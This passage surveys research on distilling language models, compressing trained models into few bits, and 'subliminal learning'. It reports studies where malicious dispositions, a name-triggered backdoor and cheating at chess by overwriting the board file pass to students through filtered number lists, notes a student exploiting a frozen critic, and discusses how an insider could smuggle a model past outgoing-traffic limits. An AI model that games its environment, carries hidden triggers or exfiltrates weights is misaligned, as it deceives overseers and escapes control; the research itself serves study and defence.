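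On-policy distillation can take much less computing than training on a teacher's solutions or reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion weights, on teacher solutions to 400,000 prompts, and it then solved 60 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems. By extrapolation, reaching 70 per cent in the same way would have taken about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation reached 70 per cent with about 77,000 further prompts and four attempts at each. It needed a ninth of the computing if the teacher's solutions already existed, and a thirtieth if someone still had to generate them. The Thinking Machines post also cites a similar result from the Qwen team. Starting from a distilled student at 55.0 per cent, reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800.

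The large savings may come more from the teacher's detailed feedback than from training on the student's own attempts. Thinking Machines changed several things at once, including the teacher. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied one factor at a time while distilling models with 8 billion weights into models with 1 billion. The students learned from the teacher's full logits whether the text was their own or the teacher's. Across medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, the best average accuracy was 72 per cent with the student's text and 73 per cent with the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. The forward version gave 71 to 73 per cent in every configuration, while the reverse version ranged from 35 to 72 and worked better on the student's own text. On-policy training did help with harder variants of the arithmetic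 task, but the benefit didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

The same experiments help explain why some training changes so few weights. At the lower of two learning rates, 85 to 90 per cent of the weights barely changed, compared with 52 to 60 per cent at a rate five times higher. The source of the student's training text made little difference. These results favour Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation, based on learning rates, over the suggestion that training on familiar text is the main cause.

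### When the teacher returns only text

On-policy distillation in this form requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which many commercial services do not provide. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the remaining task as extracting feedback on the student's current attempts from the teacher's written answers alone. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. The developer can ask the teacher to score every attempt in words, which is effective but requires constant, expensive querying, or collect the teacher's answers once and train a separate critic to give feedback in the teacher's place.

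Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat answer 200,000 prompts. Their critic gives each answer a score D, and it learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's by lowering the loss −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)). Critic updates alternate with reinforcement learning that trains the student to earn higher scores, which makes its answers harder to distinguish from the teacher's. When Chi and colleagues froze the critic, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit the critic's flaws with answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

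The method beat plain imitation for all five students on all four sets of test questions. On the main set, graded by another model, GPT-4o, the student with 14 billion weights, for example, scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after plain imitation and 52.1 with the critic. But its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. This test is a poor measure of how much ability the student acquired, because the student was within two points of its teacher before training and overtook it afterward. The comparison with plain imitation is more informative. Students that simply imitated shared more of the teacher's exact phrases but scored lower, so some of what they had learned was wording.

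Each answer has at most 1,536 tokens, so the full set takes up no more than about 650 megabytes. The critic can reuse this set throughout training, so a student can get on-policy feedback without further data from the teacher.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known case of distillation used none of these refinements. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and six smaller students. It made the students from published Qwen and Llama models, which have quite different designs from R1 (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The training set had 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, written by an intermediate version of R1 and filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and came partly from data for an earlier model. DeepSeek trained each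 student on the full set two or three times with the ordinary text loss.

The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. At 17 bits per token, they take up at most 9.2 gigabytes, compared with 671 gigabytes for the teacher's weights at 8 bits each. A 1-megabit-per-second link could deliver the examples in about 20 hours and the weights in about 62 days.

The students' scores as of January 2025 are below. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming tasks. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which estimates a model's level in programming contests.

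| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
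| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The 32-billion-weight student reached 91 per cent of its teacher's AIME score and 87 per cent of its scores in science and programming, with a twentieth of the weights. DeepSeek also trained the same base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, against 72.6 for the student. The teacher's examples thus replaced a great deal of trial and error. By DeepSeek's account, creating the training data took only 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours that went into R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero.

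Besides the file, the receiver needs computing power and a capable base model. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, one pass through the data takes the 32-billion-weight Qwen student about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. The Llama student, with 70 billion weights, did slightly worse on AIME than the Qwen student, even though both were trained on the same data.

Unlike R1, the students were not trained with reinforcement learning, though DeepSeek expected it would improve them substantially. They scored slightly below R1 on the easier mathematics problems but far below it in contest programming. DeepSeek published the students' results only for mathematics, science and programming, so the scores don't show how much of R1's factual knowledge or writing ability they acquired.

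The students seemed to gain more than a new style. The 13-number updates described earlier, by contrast, probably drew out abilities their base model already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether training added new abilities by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting how many problems they solved at least once. Models trained with reinforcement learning stayed within the range of problems their base model could solve. The 7-billion-weight R1 student went beyond that range, which suggests that it learned ways of reasoning from the solutions that it could not have found by sampling alone.

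Other groups soon trained their own student models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys projects that collected R1's solutions to mathematics and programming problems, checked them and trained small models on the checked solutions.

### How many examples a student needs

A student model learns most from the first examples. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the student's score rose steeply over the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, then by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts doubled. Going from 60 to 70 per cent would take five times as many prompts, or about four percentage points per doubling. If the trend holds, a cap that halved the number of examples would lower such a student's score by only about four points.

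A narrow skill can take far fewer examples. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained students on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as sorting words or tracking objects as people swap them. They chose tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Most tasks have 250 examples, and the students trained on three fifths of them, or about 150. In most configurations, the trained student did better than the untrained one. Even at 1,000 tokens each, 150 solutions come to about 320 kilobytes.

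More data doesn't help a student that has little to learn from it. Kajitsuka and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights learned from solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems. Most of the students performed worse afterward. They had already been trained extensively on mathematics, and the new training may have damaged their existing abilities. The number of examples a student needs, like the size of a weight update, therefore depends on what the student has already learned.

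### When a small student fails to learn from a strong teacher

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran the earlier experiment, and reported in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students with 3 billion weights or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning traces or larger teachers. These students did better with shorter, simpler solutions. Researchers call this the capacity gap. If it is general, it would partly protect the strongest models from distillation, because small models could not learn from their outputs however wide the channel was.

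*Scale or Reason?* (2025) found a similar threshold. Training on reasoning traces reliably helped students with about 7 billion weights or more. Smaller students often followed dead ends or restated the problem. Across all sizes, traces that led to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those that led to correct ones, so a small student could use more computing than a model that answered directly and still do worse.

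The gap looks less important in practice. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both the weaker and the stronger teacher solved, which isolates the effect of the writing but removes the stronger teacher's main advantage. Kajitsuka and colleagues restored that advantage by using every problem each teacher solved. They then looked for tasks on which the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher and larger students did not. This pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation worked when the teachers differed in size, and in 2 of 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students still did at least as well as the other's, mostly because it supplied more correct solutions. Most of these results come from single training runs with small test sets, so the counts are rough.

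Developers can also work around the gap. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning makes a model good at solving problems but does not train it to write solutions that a small model can follow. Li and colleagues got better results by mixing long solutions with short ones, or solutions from a strong teacher with those from a weaker one. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) proposes a way to choose a teacher before a full training run. The method measures how a small sample of the teacher's text would change the student's weights. On mathematics tasks, this measure predicted the student's final accuracy better than the teacher's own score did.

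## The fewest bits that can carry a trained model

DeepSeek's student models learned from 4.3 billion tokens, but many of the bits in that text probably taught them nothing, because they only determined the exact wording. Setting a cap that would prevent a transfer requires knowing the fewest bits that could carry a trained model. That minimum depends on what the receiver already has and how much computing the sender and receiver can do.

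### Sending the training data

A sender can transmit the training data and let the receiver repeat the training. Prequential coding does this efficiently by compressing the data with the same model that is learning from it. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), the two sides must already share the network design, initial weights, training procedure and, for labeling tasks, the inputs.

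The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained model's predictions. Standard compression methods spend about log₂(1/p) bits on an item to which the model gives probability p, so an item with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and an item with a probability of 1/1,000 costs ten. The receiver decodes the batch, and both sides train on it. They now have the same slightly better model, which they use for the next batch. If Pₜ is the model after t batches and Xₜ is the next batch, the total length is

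L = Σₜ log₂(1/Pₜ(Xₜ)).

At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained model, although nobody has sent a single weight.

This works very well when the data become predictable. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), the data were the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits. A label with ten possible values takes 3.3 bits, so the full set takes about 199,000 bits. Prequential coding reduced this to 4,100 bits, and the resulting network was 99.5 per cent accurate on new digits.

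Text never becomes that predictable. The average cost of the code has two parts:

Σₜ H(Xₜ) + Σₜ KL(P\*‖Pₜ),

where P\* is the true source of the data and H is its entropy, the number of bits that even a perfect predictor needs on average. The second sum shrinks as the model improves, but the first keeps growing at the same rate. With a series of fair coin tosses, for example, there is nothing to learn, yet every toss costs a bit. At five bits per token, 2 billion tokens of text take 1.25 gigabytes. A model with 100 million weights takes only 0.4 gigabytes, even at 32 bits per weight, so the sender would do better to copy the file.

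### Choosing from the student's own proposals

The receiver can use any text of the kind a good teacher would write. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) explains how to exploit this by analogy with an old method of secret writing. Two people own the same edition of a book, and the sender transmits only the positions of the letters that spell out the message. Two computers can generate the same "book" by running the same pseudorandom number generator from the same seed. The more the book resembles the message, the sooner the sender finds a suitable passage and the smaller the number that identifies it.

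In requential coding, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Requential Coding*, the student writes the book. The sender and receiver each have a copy of the untrained student, and they agree on the training procedure, the batch size and a seed. They then repeat four steps:

1. The student and the seed define a numbered series of proposals, each of them a possible batch of training text.
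2. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the proposals. It accepts one by a rule that makes accepted batches follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The sender transmits the number of the accepted proposal.
4. The receiver regenerates that proposal from the seed, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The teacher itself never leaves the sender.

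Suppose, for example, that the student gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent of being the capital of Australia, while the teacher gives them 75, 12.5 and 12.5. In the simplest version of the rule, the sender accepts a proposal y with probability Q(y)/(R·P(y)), where Q is the teacher's probability, P is the student's and R is the largest ratio of Q to P, here 3. The sender always accepts Canberra, but accepts Sydney only one time in 12 and Melbourne one time in six. If the series begins with Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra, the sender will probably reject the first two and transmit the number 3, Canberra's position in the series. Over many series, 75 per cent of the accepted words are Canberra, which matches the teacher's probability.

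In principle, the choice costs about KL(Q‖P), which is 0.81 bits here. Compressing a word from the teacher with the student's predictions would cost 1.88 bits on average, and the difference of 1.06 bits is the entropy of the teacher's answer. The catch is that the number 3 takes four bits in the code that Qiu and colleagues use for whole numbers. This overhead wipes out the saving for one word, so in their scheme one number selects an entire batch. With a more efficient acceptance rule, they prove that the expected total is at most

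Σₜ [KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21],

where Qₜ and Pₜ are the teacher and student at step t and each divergence is for a whole batch. With batches of 100,000 tokens or more, the last two terms hardly matter. If the student already agrees with the teacher, the sender can accept the first proposal, and the message takes only a few bits however long and unpredictable the batch is.

The number of bits needed also depends on how far ahead the teacher is. Qiu and colleagues start both models from the same weights and train the teacher on real data while the student learns from the teacher's selections, so the teacher stays only slightly ahead. They also average the teacher's weights over recent steps so the student doesn't have to follow every random fluctuation. From time to time, they reset the teacher to the student's state and retrain it until it is as good as before, which usually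 brings the two models closer together.

### Bits per weight

Qiu and colleagues trained models with about 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens from three sources: ordinary web text, web text split into single characters, and small images split into pixels. Requential coding used roughly 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. In all three cases, the requential code for the finished student took less than 4 bits per weight, or 50 megabytes in total, though it was closer to that limit for ordinary web text. The prequential code was larger than the weights stored at 32 bits each.

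Qiu and colleagues also trained "compute-optimal" models, which learn from about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of computing. These needed close to 1 bit per weight, and the number fell as the models grew. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would take up 125 gigabytes instead of the usual 2 terabytes. A 1-gigabit-per-second link could deliver it in 17 minutes rather than 4.4 hours, and a 1-megabit-per-second link in 12 days rather than 185. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they tested had about a billion weights.

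Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. Qiu and colleagues measured how long a code each larger model needed to match the final loss of their smallest model. The code became shorter as the number of weights increased about a hundredfold, mainly because larger models learn more from each example. Some of the reduction, however, comes from the extra computing that a larger model does while encoding and decoding, and Qiu and colleagues think that small models might also compress further with a large model's help. Groups of up to eight students, all learning from the same messages, also reached the loss of a single student with fewer bits when their predictions were averaged.

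Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the message without transmitting a model. They drew each batch directly from the teacher, which gives the same statistical result as transmission, and added up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computing as ordinary training. They estimate that a real message would differ from the calculated length by less than 1 per cent, but their proof assumes that the sender can examine an unlimited number of proposals. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) provides a guarantee for a limited number.

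The method may not give the shortest possible code either. The code can only get longer during training, even if the student later forgets some of what it learned, and a better sequence of teachers might shorten it.

### Structure and randomness

A related theory separates what a model can learn from a dataset from what it can only memorise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs that can predict some data X within a time limit T. They choose the program P\* that minimises

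|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

which is the length of the program plus the average length of the data when compressed with it. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing can extract. The other term is the randomness that remains. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity because a very short program predicts them as well as any program can. A long run of identical symbols has almost none either, because a short program predicts it perfectly.

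Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and take the length of the requential code as an estimate of |P\*|. For a cruder estimate, they add up how far the loss at each training step exceeded the final loss. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, but the cruder estimate is typically several times larger. It approximates the length of a requential code whose teacher never changes. A sender who has the finished model but not its earlier versions might therefore need several times as many bits.

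More than 99 per cent of the information in a collection of small images was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Of the natural data tested, text had the highest epiplexity, which is the amount of structure a learner with limited computing power can extract, even though it contained less total information than the images. So the number of bits sent over a link is a poor guide to how much the receiver can learn from them.

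Epiplexity depends on the time limit, and a learner with more computing can need a much shorter description. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which a fixed rule switches each cell on or off based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Models with little computing learned a growing collection of patterns that let them predict the final state directly. Above a certain amount of computing, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better. Its estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because it had learned the simple rule.

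AlphaZero, a more familiar example, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its trained weights fill megabytes, but the rules and the learning program are short. Someone could send only those, and a receiver could use them to train a comparable player with thousands of hours on specialised chips. No cap on bits could plausibly stop a message that small. Language models are harder to send this way because the receiver also needs the training data, though much of that may be public.

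### The price in computing

The sender's main difficulty is finding an acceptable proposal. A practical version of the method examines about 2^KL proposals for each message. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, each token accounts for 0.05 bits, so a batch of 524,288 tokens requires about 26,000 bits. The sender would then have to examine about 2^26,000 proposals, which no computer could do.

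The obstacle is fairly general. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) proves Flamich and Gündüz's result that any method that picks from a shared series of random samples needs a number of samples that grows at least exponentially with the information sent. Faster methods exist for some distributions with a simple shape. In *Faster Relative Entropy Coding with Greedy Rejection Coding* (2023), for example, the search grows only in proportion to the KL divergence. A language model's probabilities for whole batches of text are probably not simple enough for such methods. Even in image compression, *Compression as Adaptation* (2026) uses relative entropy coding only for a light final refinement because of the number of candidates.

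The sender can avoid the impossible search by splitting the message into small pieces. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, did this with the weights of image classifiers. Their program divides the weights into blocks, searches a shared list of random candidates for each block and stores the selected candidate's number. A block stored in 16 bits requires 65,536 candidates, which is manageable. They shrank one network from 60 megabytes to 384 kilobytes, and its error rate rose only from 6.5 to 6.57 per cent. At 135 kilobytes, the error rate was 10 per cent. The compression took about a day on one chip.

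Smaller pieces also make requential coding feasible, but the sender then incurs the overhead much more often. The following figures come from Qiu and colleagues' formulas for a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, assuming a constant divergence of 0.05 bits per token. The last column compares the sender's computation with that of training the model once.

| Tokens per message | Total size | Sender's computing |
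|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,030 gigabytes | 3.3 times training |
| 60 | 509 gigabytes | 7.3 times |
| 100 | 385 gigabytes | 23 times |
| 200 | 277 gigabytes | 685 times |
| 400 | 212 gigabytes | 700,000 times |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits each takes very little computing and produces a file of about 500 gigabytes. With requential coding, the sender would need more than seven training runs' worth of computing to produce a smaller file, and about 4,700 runs' worth to halve it to 250 gigabytes. A better code for the numbers could reduce the overhead, especially for short messages, but the search would still grow exponentially with message length.

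The receiver needs less computation than the sender, but still a lot. It has to generate only the accepted proposals, so decoding takes about as many operations as ordinary training. For a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 chips nearly a year at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each. The receiver's copy of the student also has to match the sender's exactly at every step, because even a slight difference could make the same number point to a different text.

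The receiver ends up with a student that only approximates the teacher. It also saves no computing compared with training its own model. It does gain whatever the teacher learned from data the receiver doesn't have.

The method also requires a willing sender who can run the teacher and compare its probabilities with the student's. An insider smuggling a model past a limit on outgoing traffic could do this, but a rival who can only buy a model's outputs would have to use ordinary distillation.

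A sender can therefore meet a tighter cap on bits by using more computing, but for a complete model the practical range is narrow. Reducing 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes takes very little computing, and reaching perhaps 300 takes an enormous amount, while the theoretical 125 remains out of reach. A shared base model could save far more, as the 26-byte TinyLoRA update suggests. Requential coding doesn't require the student to start from random weights, so two groups with the same trained model would need bits and computing only for what further training adds. Qiu and colleagues did not measure that case, which matters most when a developer has already published a strong base model.

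## How dispositions pass through training data

DeepSeek's student models learned mathematics from worked solutions. A student model can also acquire a trait from text that has no visible connection to it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and described it in *Nature* in April 2026. A channel too narrow to teach a difficult skill might therefore still change how a model behaves, without readers of the text noticing.

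### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher receives a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it to love cats and think about them all the time. The researchers ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student starts as the same model and trains on the remaining lists with the ordinary text loss, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

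The transfer involves very little data. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists. A list of ten three-digit numbers contains at most about 100 bits, so 10,000 such lists contain at most about 125 kilobytes.

Cloud and colleagues found strong, consistent effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The results were less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with published weights, where only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes passed to the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that other kinds of text, including code and reasoning traces, can also transmit dispositions.

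Two of the original checks help rule out a hidden message that any model could decode. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, even though the numbers stayed the same. Traits also did not pass to students with a different base model, which should have been able to learn from such a message.

Harmful dispositions can pass the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be malicious and trained a student model on number lists the teacher generated. The student gave misaligned answers 29.55 per cent of the time.

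### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their content, moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

The argument is short. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, work through a version of it for language models. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to the shared starting weights. On any text, its logits then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each logit responds to each weight. A student that trains to match the teacher's probabilities takes its first step in the direction FΔ, where

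F = JᵀΛJ, averaged over the text,

and Λ depends only on the starting model's probabilities. The student's step agrees with the teacher's change to the extent that the product

Δ·FΔ

is positive. This product equals the average variance of the logit changes JΔ across the possible next tokens, and a variance cannot be negative. If Δ came from a training step that strengthened the trait, a student's step with a component along Δ strengthens it too.

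A model with two weights illustrates this. It multiplies two input numbers by the weights and adds the results, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to give a higher output for the input (1, 2) moves its weights to 0.1 and 0.2. The student never receives that input and is trained only to match the teacher's output of 0.3 for (1, 1). One small step raises both of the student's weights equally, say to 0.03, and its output for (1, 2) rises from 0 to 0.09. Training the student on (2, −1) instead would not have changed its weights, because the teacher and student both output 0 for that input.

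The theorem therefore assumes shared starting weights, a small change in the teacher, and data on which that change has some effect. It covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps have no such guarantee, and that a teacher whose weights have moved far from the starting point can be harder to follow, even though its outputs give a stronger signal.

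*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested what happens over many training steps. The network had ten outputs for the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified an average of 55 per cent of real digits correctly over 100 runs, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

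The student's steps were only very slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, but the alignment was positive on 78 per cent of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

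Liu and colleagues found a similar build-up in language models. How strongly a single list favoured the trait correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with the change that list produced in the student. For groups of lists over 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85.

### Beyond preferences

Liking cats is a trait that can be described in a sentence. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complex traits could pass in the same way, including a skill the student lacked entirely.

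For this skill, Dubiński and colleagues created a small neural network with 420 random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict the network's outputs. Its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the correct outputs (R² = 0.92). The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions. The researchers discarded texts containing digits or words from the task, and also removed such tokens from the teacher's probabilities.

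A student that learned from the teacher's 32 most probable next tokens at each position reached an R² of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the best linear formula fitted directly to the correct examples. A student that trained only on the sampled tokens scored 0.00, no better than always guessing the average. It did learn the format, since all its answers consisted of four whole numbers, while only 3 in 3,000 of the original model's answers did.

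The 0.38 was the best of three results. With two other random networks, the students reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula's 0.27 and 0.26. Averaged over all three, the students did about as well as the formula. That is still remarkable for models trained without any examples of the task, but it is weak evidence that they learned much of the network's more complicated behaviour.

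A teacher model passed letter-counting skill to a student through sampled tokens alone. The base model already had some ability to count how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, but was right only 27.3 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to do this with 95.2 per cent accuracy, then had it answer 11,000 general instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers reached 59.8 per cent. In a version where training changed more parts of the network, the student reached 44.1 per cent, while a control student trained on the base model's answers scored 26.6 per cent.

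The third trait was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The teacher answered in French if the prompt mentioned a female name and in English otherwise. Three students learned from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number lists, which contained neither names nor French. On average, they answered 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names in French, and they never used French for the others. The rate ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent across students and averaged 20.2 per cent for names the teacher hadn't trained on.

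In the last test, the model played chess against a computer opponent it could beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the board. The teacher tried to cheat in nearly every game. Students trained on 100,000 number lists from this teacher cheated or tried to in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Control students trained on other teachers' numbers did so in at most 7.3 per cent. Each student's rate is based on only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher had rates of at least 50 per cent.

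| Trait | What the student learned from | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network (R²) | Top 32 probabilities | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Random network (R²) | Sampled tokens | Almost no valid answers | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Letter counting | Sampled tokens | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| French after a female name | Top 32 probabilities | Not reported | 23.5% | 95.5% |
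| Cheating at chess | Top 32 probabilities | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The backdoor could also pass through sampled tokens, but this took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many as with probabilities. The student reached 17.0 per cent French on female names at its best and 8.5 per cent at the end of training. Its teacher was built differently, so the comparison is loose. The sampled lists may have taken fewer bits. They hold perhaps 56 megabytes, while the probabilities for 90,000 lists, at 16 bits each for the 29 tokens that can occur in a list, would take up about 235 megabytes. A cap on the number of answers would restrict the sampled route much more than a cap on bits would.

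### How fragile the effect is

Changing the system prompt alone can make the trait disappear. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With Qwen's standard system prompt in both training and testing, 50.4 per cent of the student's answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9 per cent before training. When the prompt was omitted only in testing, the figure was 12.9 per cent. Activating the trained adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect.

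The size of the adapter matters too. For each animal that showed the effect, it was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect when they trained all the weights of three different models, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of adaptive methods such as Adam. In the backdoor experiment, putting adapters of the same rank on more parts of the network reduced the French answers to 1 per cent or less.

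Even so, calling subliminal learning an artifact of adapters seems too strong. Kitkana and Arora trained every weight of their small network, so the effect doesn't require adapters. Lawrence Feng argues in a LessWrong post, which Chen and colleagues cite, that it occurs at every adapter rank given the right learning rate and enough data. Many fine-tuning services also use adapters, so even an effect confined to them would reach a lot of models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains the GPT models that showed the strongest effects.

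Student models often pick up a slightly different trait from the one their teacher has. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much training on each teacher's output raised the probability of 30 possible answers, such as colours or cities. In 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, training on output from a teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of green more than that of emerald. Related traits tended to rise together, so the student's preference was roughly similar to the teacher's. A developer who tested only for the teacher's exact trait could miss the transfer.

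### What the student picks up

Zur and colleagues suggested that numbers can carry a preference because some numbers and words are entangled, so making a number more probable also makes a certain animal's name more probable. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persisted without the entangled numbers. They traced it to a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. Leaving those positions out of the training eliminated the effect.

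To explain how the signal becomes a preference, Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations (the internal values it computes as it processes text). They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and found that training shifted the student's in nearly the same direction. Data from a teacher with this shift removed had almost no effect on a student. Across 16 animals, when adding an animal's vector directly to the base model's activations did not change the model's preference, the preference for that animal also did not pass to a student through numbers.

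The steering account explains why the base model matters. The same vector has effects that make sense to a reader, such as talk of cats, and also changes unrelated outputs in ways peculiar to one model. Filtering removes the effects a reader would recognize but leaves the other changes, and only a model with a similar internal layout can recover the vector from them.

A single steering vector at one layer is too simple a description of the skills that students learned in *Beyond Owls*, though it may be adequate for preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the random network's outputs, and it matched the student on ordinary inputs, with an R² of 0.39. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's R² dropped to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. In letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8 per cent and the student reached 59.8.

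Researchers can also use steering vectors to measure how much data it takes to pass on a trait. Chen and colleagues gave a teacher a known vector and trained only a vector in the student, so that they could compare the two. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, the vectors matched almost perfectly after a few hundred lists of numbers, but when it learned from sampled tokens, the match was still far from that close after tens of thousands. A few hundred lists therefore contain enough information to identify the trait, but the randomness of sampling makes it hard to recover.

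Early in training, the student mainly learns the parts of the vector that strongly affect which numbers the teacher writes. Recovering the other parts takes more steps, and these steps also amplify the sampling noise. In the end, the noise in each direction approaches

1/(Nλ),

where N is the number of tokens and λ measures how strongly that direction affects the numbers. A direction with a hundredth of the effect needs a hundred times as many tokens for the same precision. With 500 lists, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose, whereas with 8,000 lists it kept falling for 880 steps. Asking the same 500 prompts repeatedly helped as much as adding new prompts, because either way the student got fresh samples. Limiting a customer to text, and to a modest amount of it, should thus weaken hidden traits. Chen and colleagues tested only steering vectors, however, and ordinary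 training may behave differently.

### Finding and blocking a hidden trait

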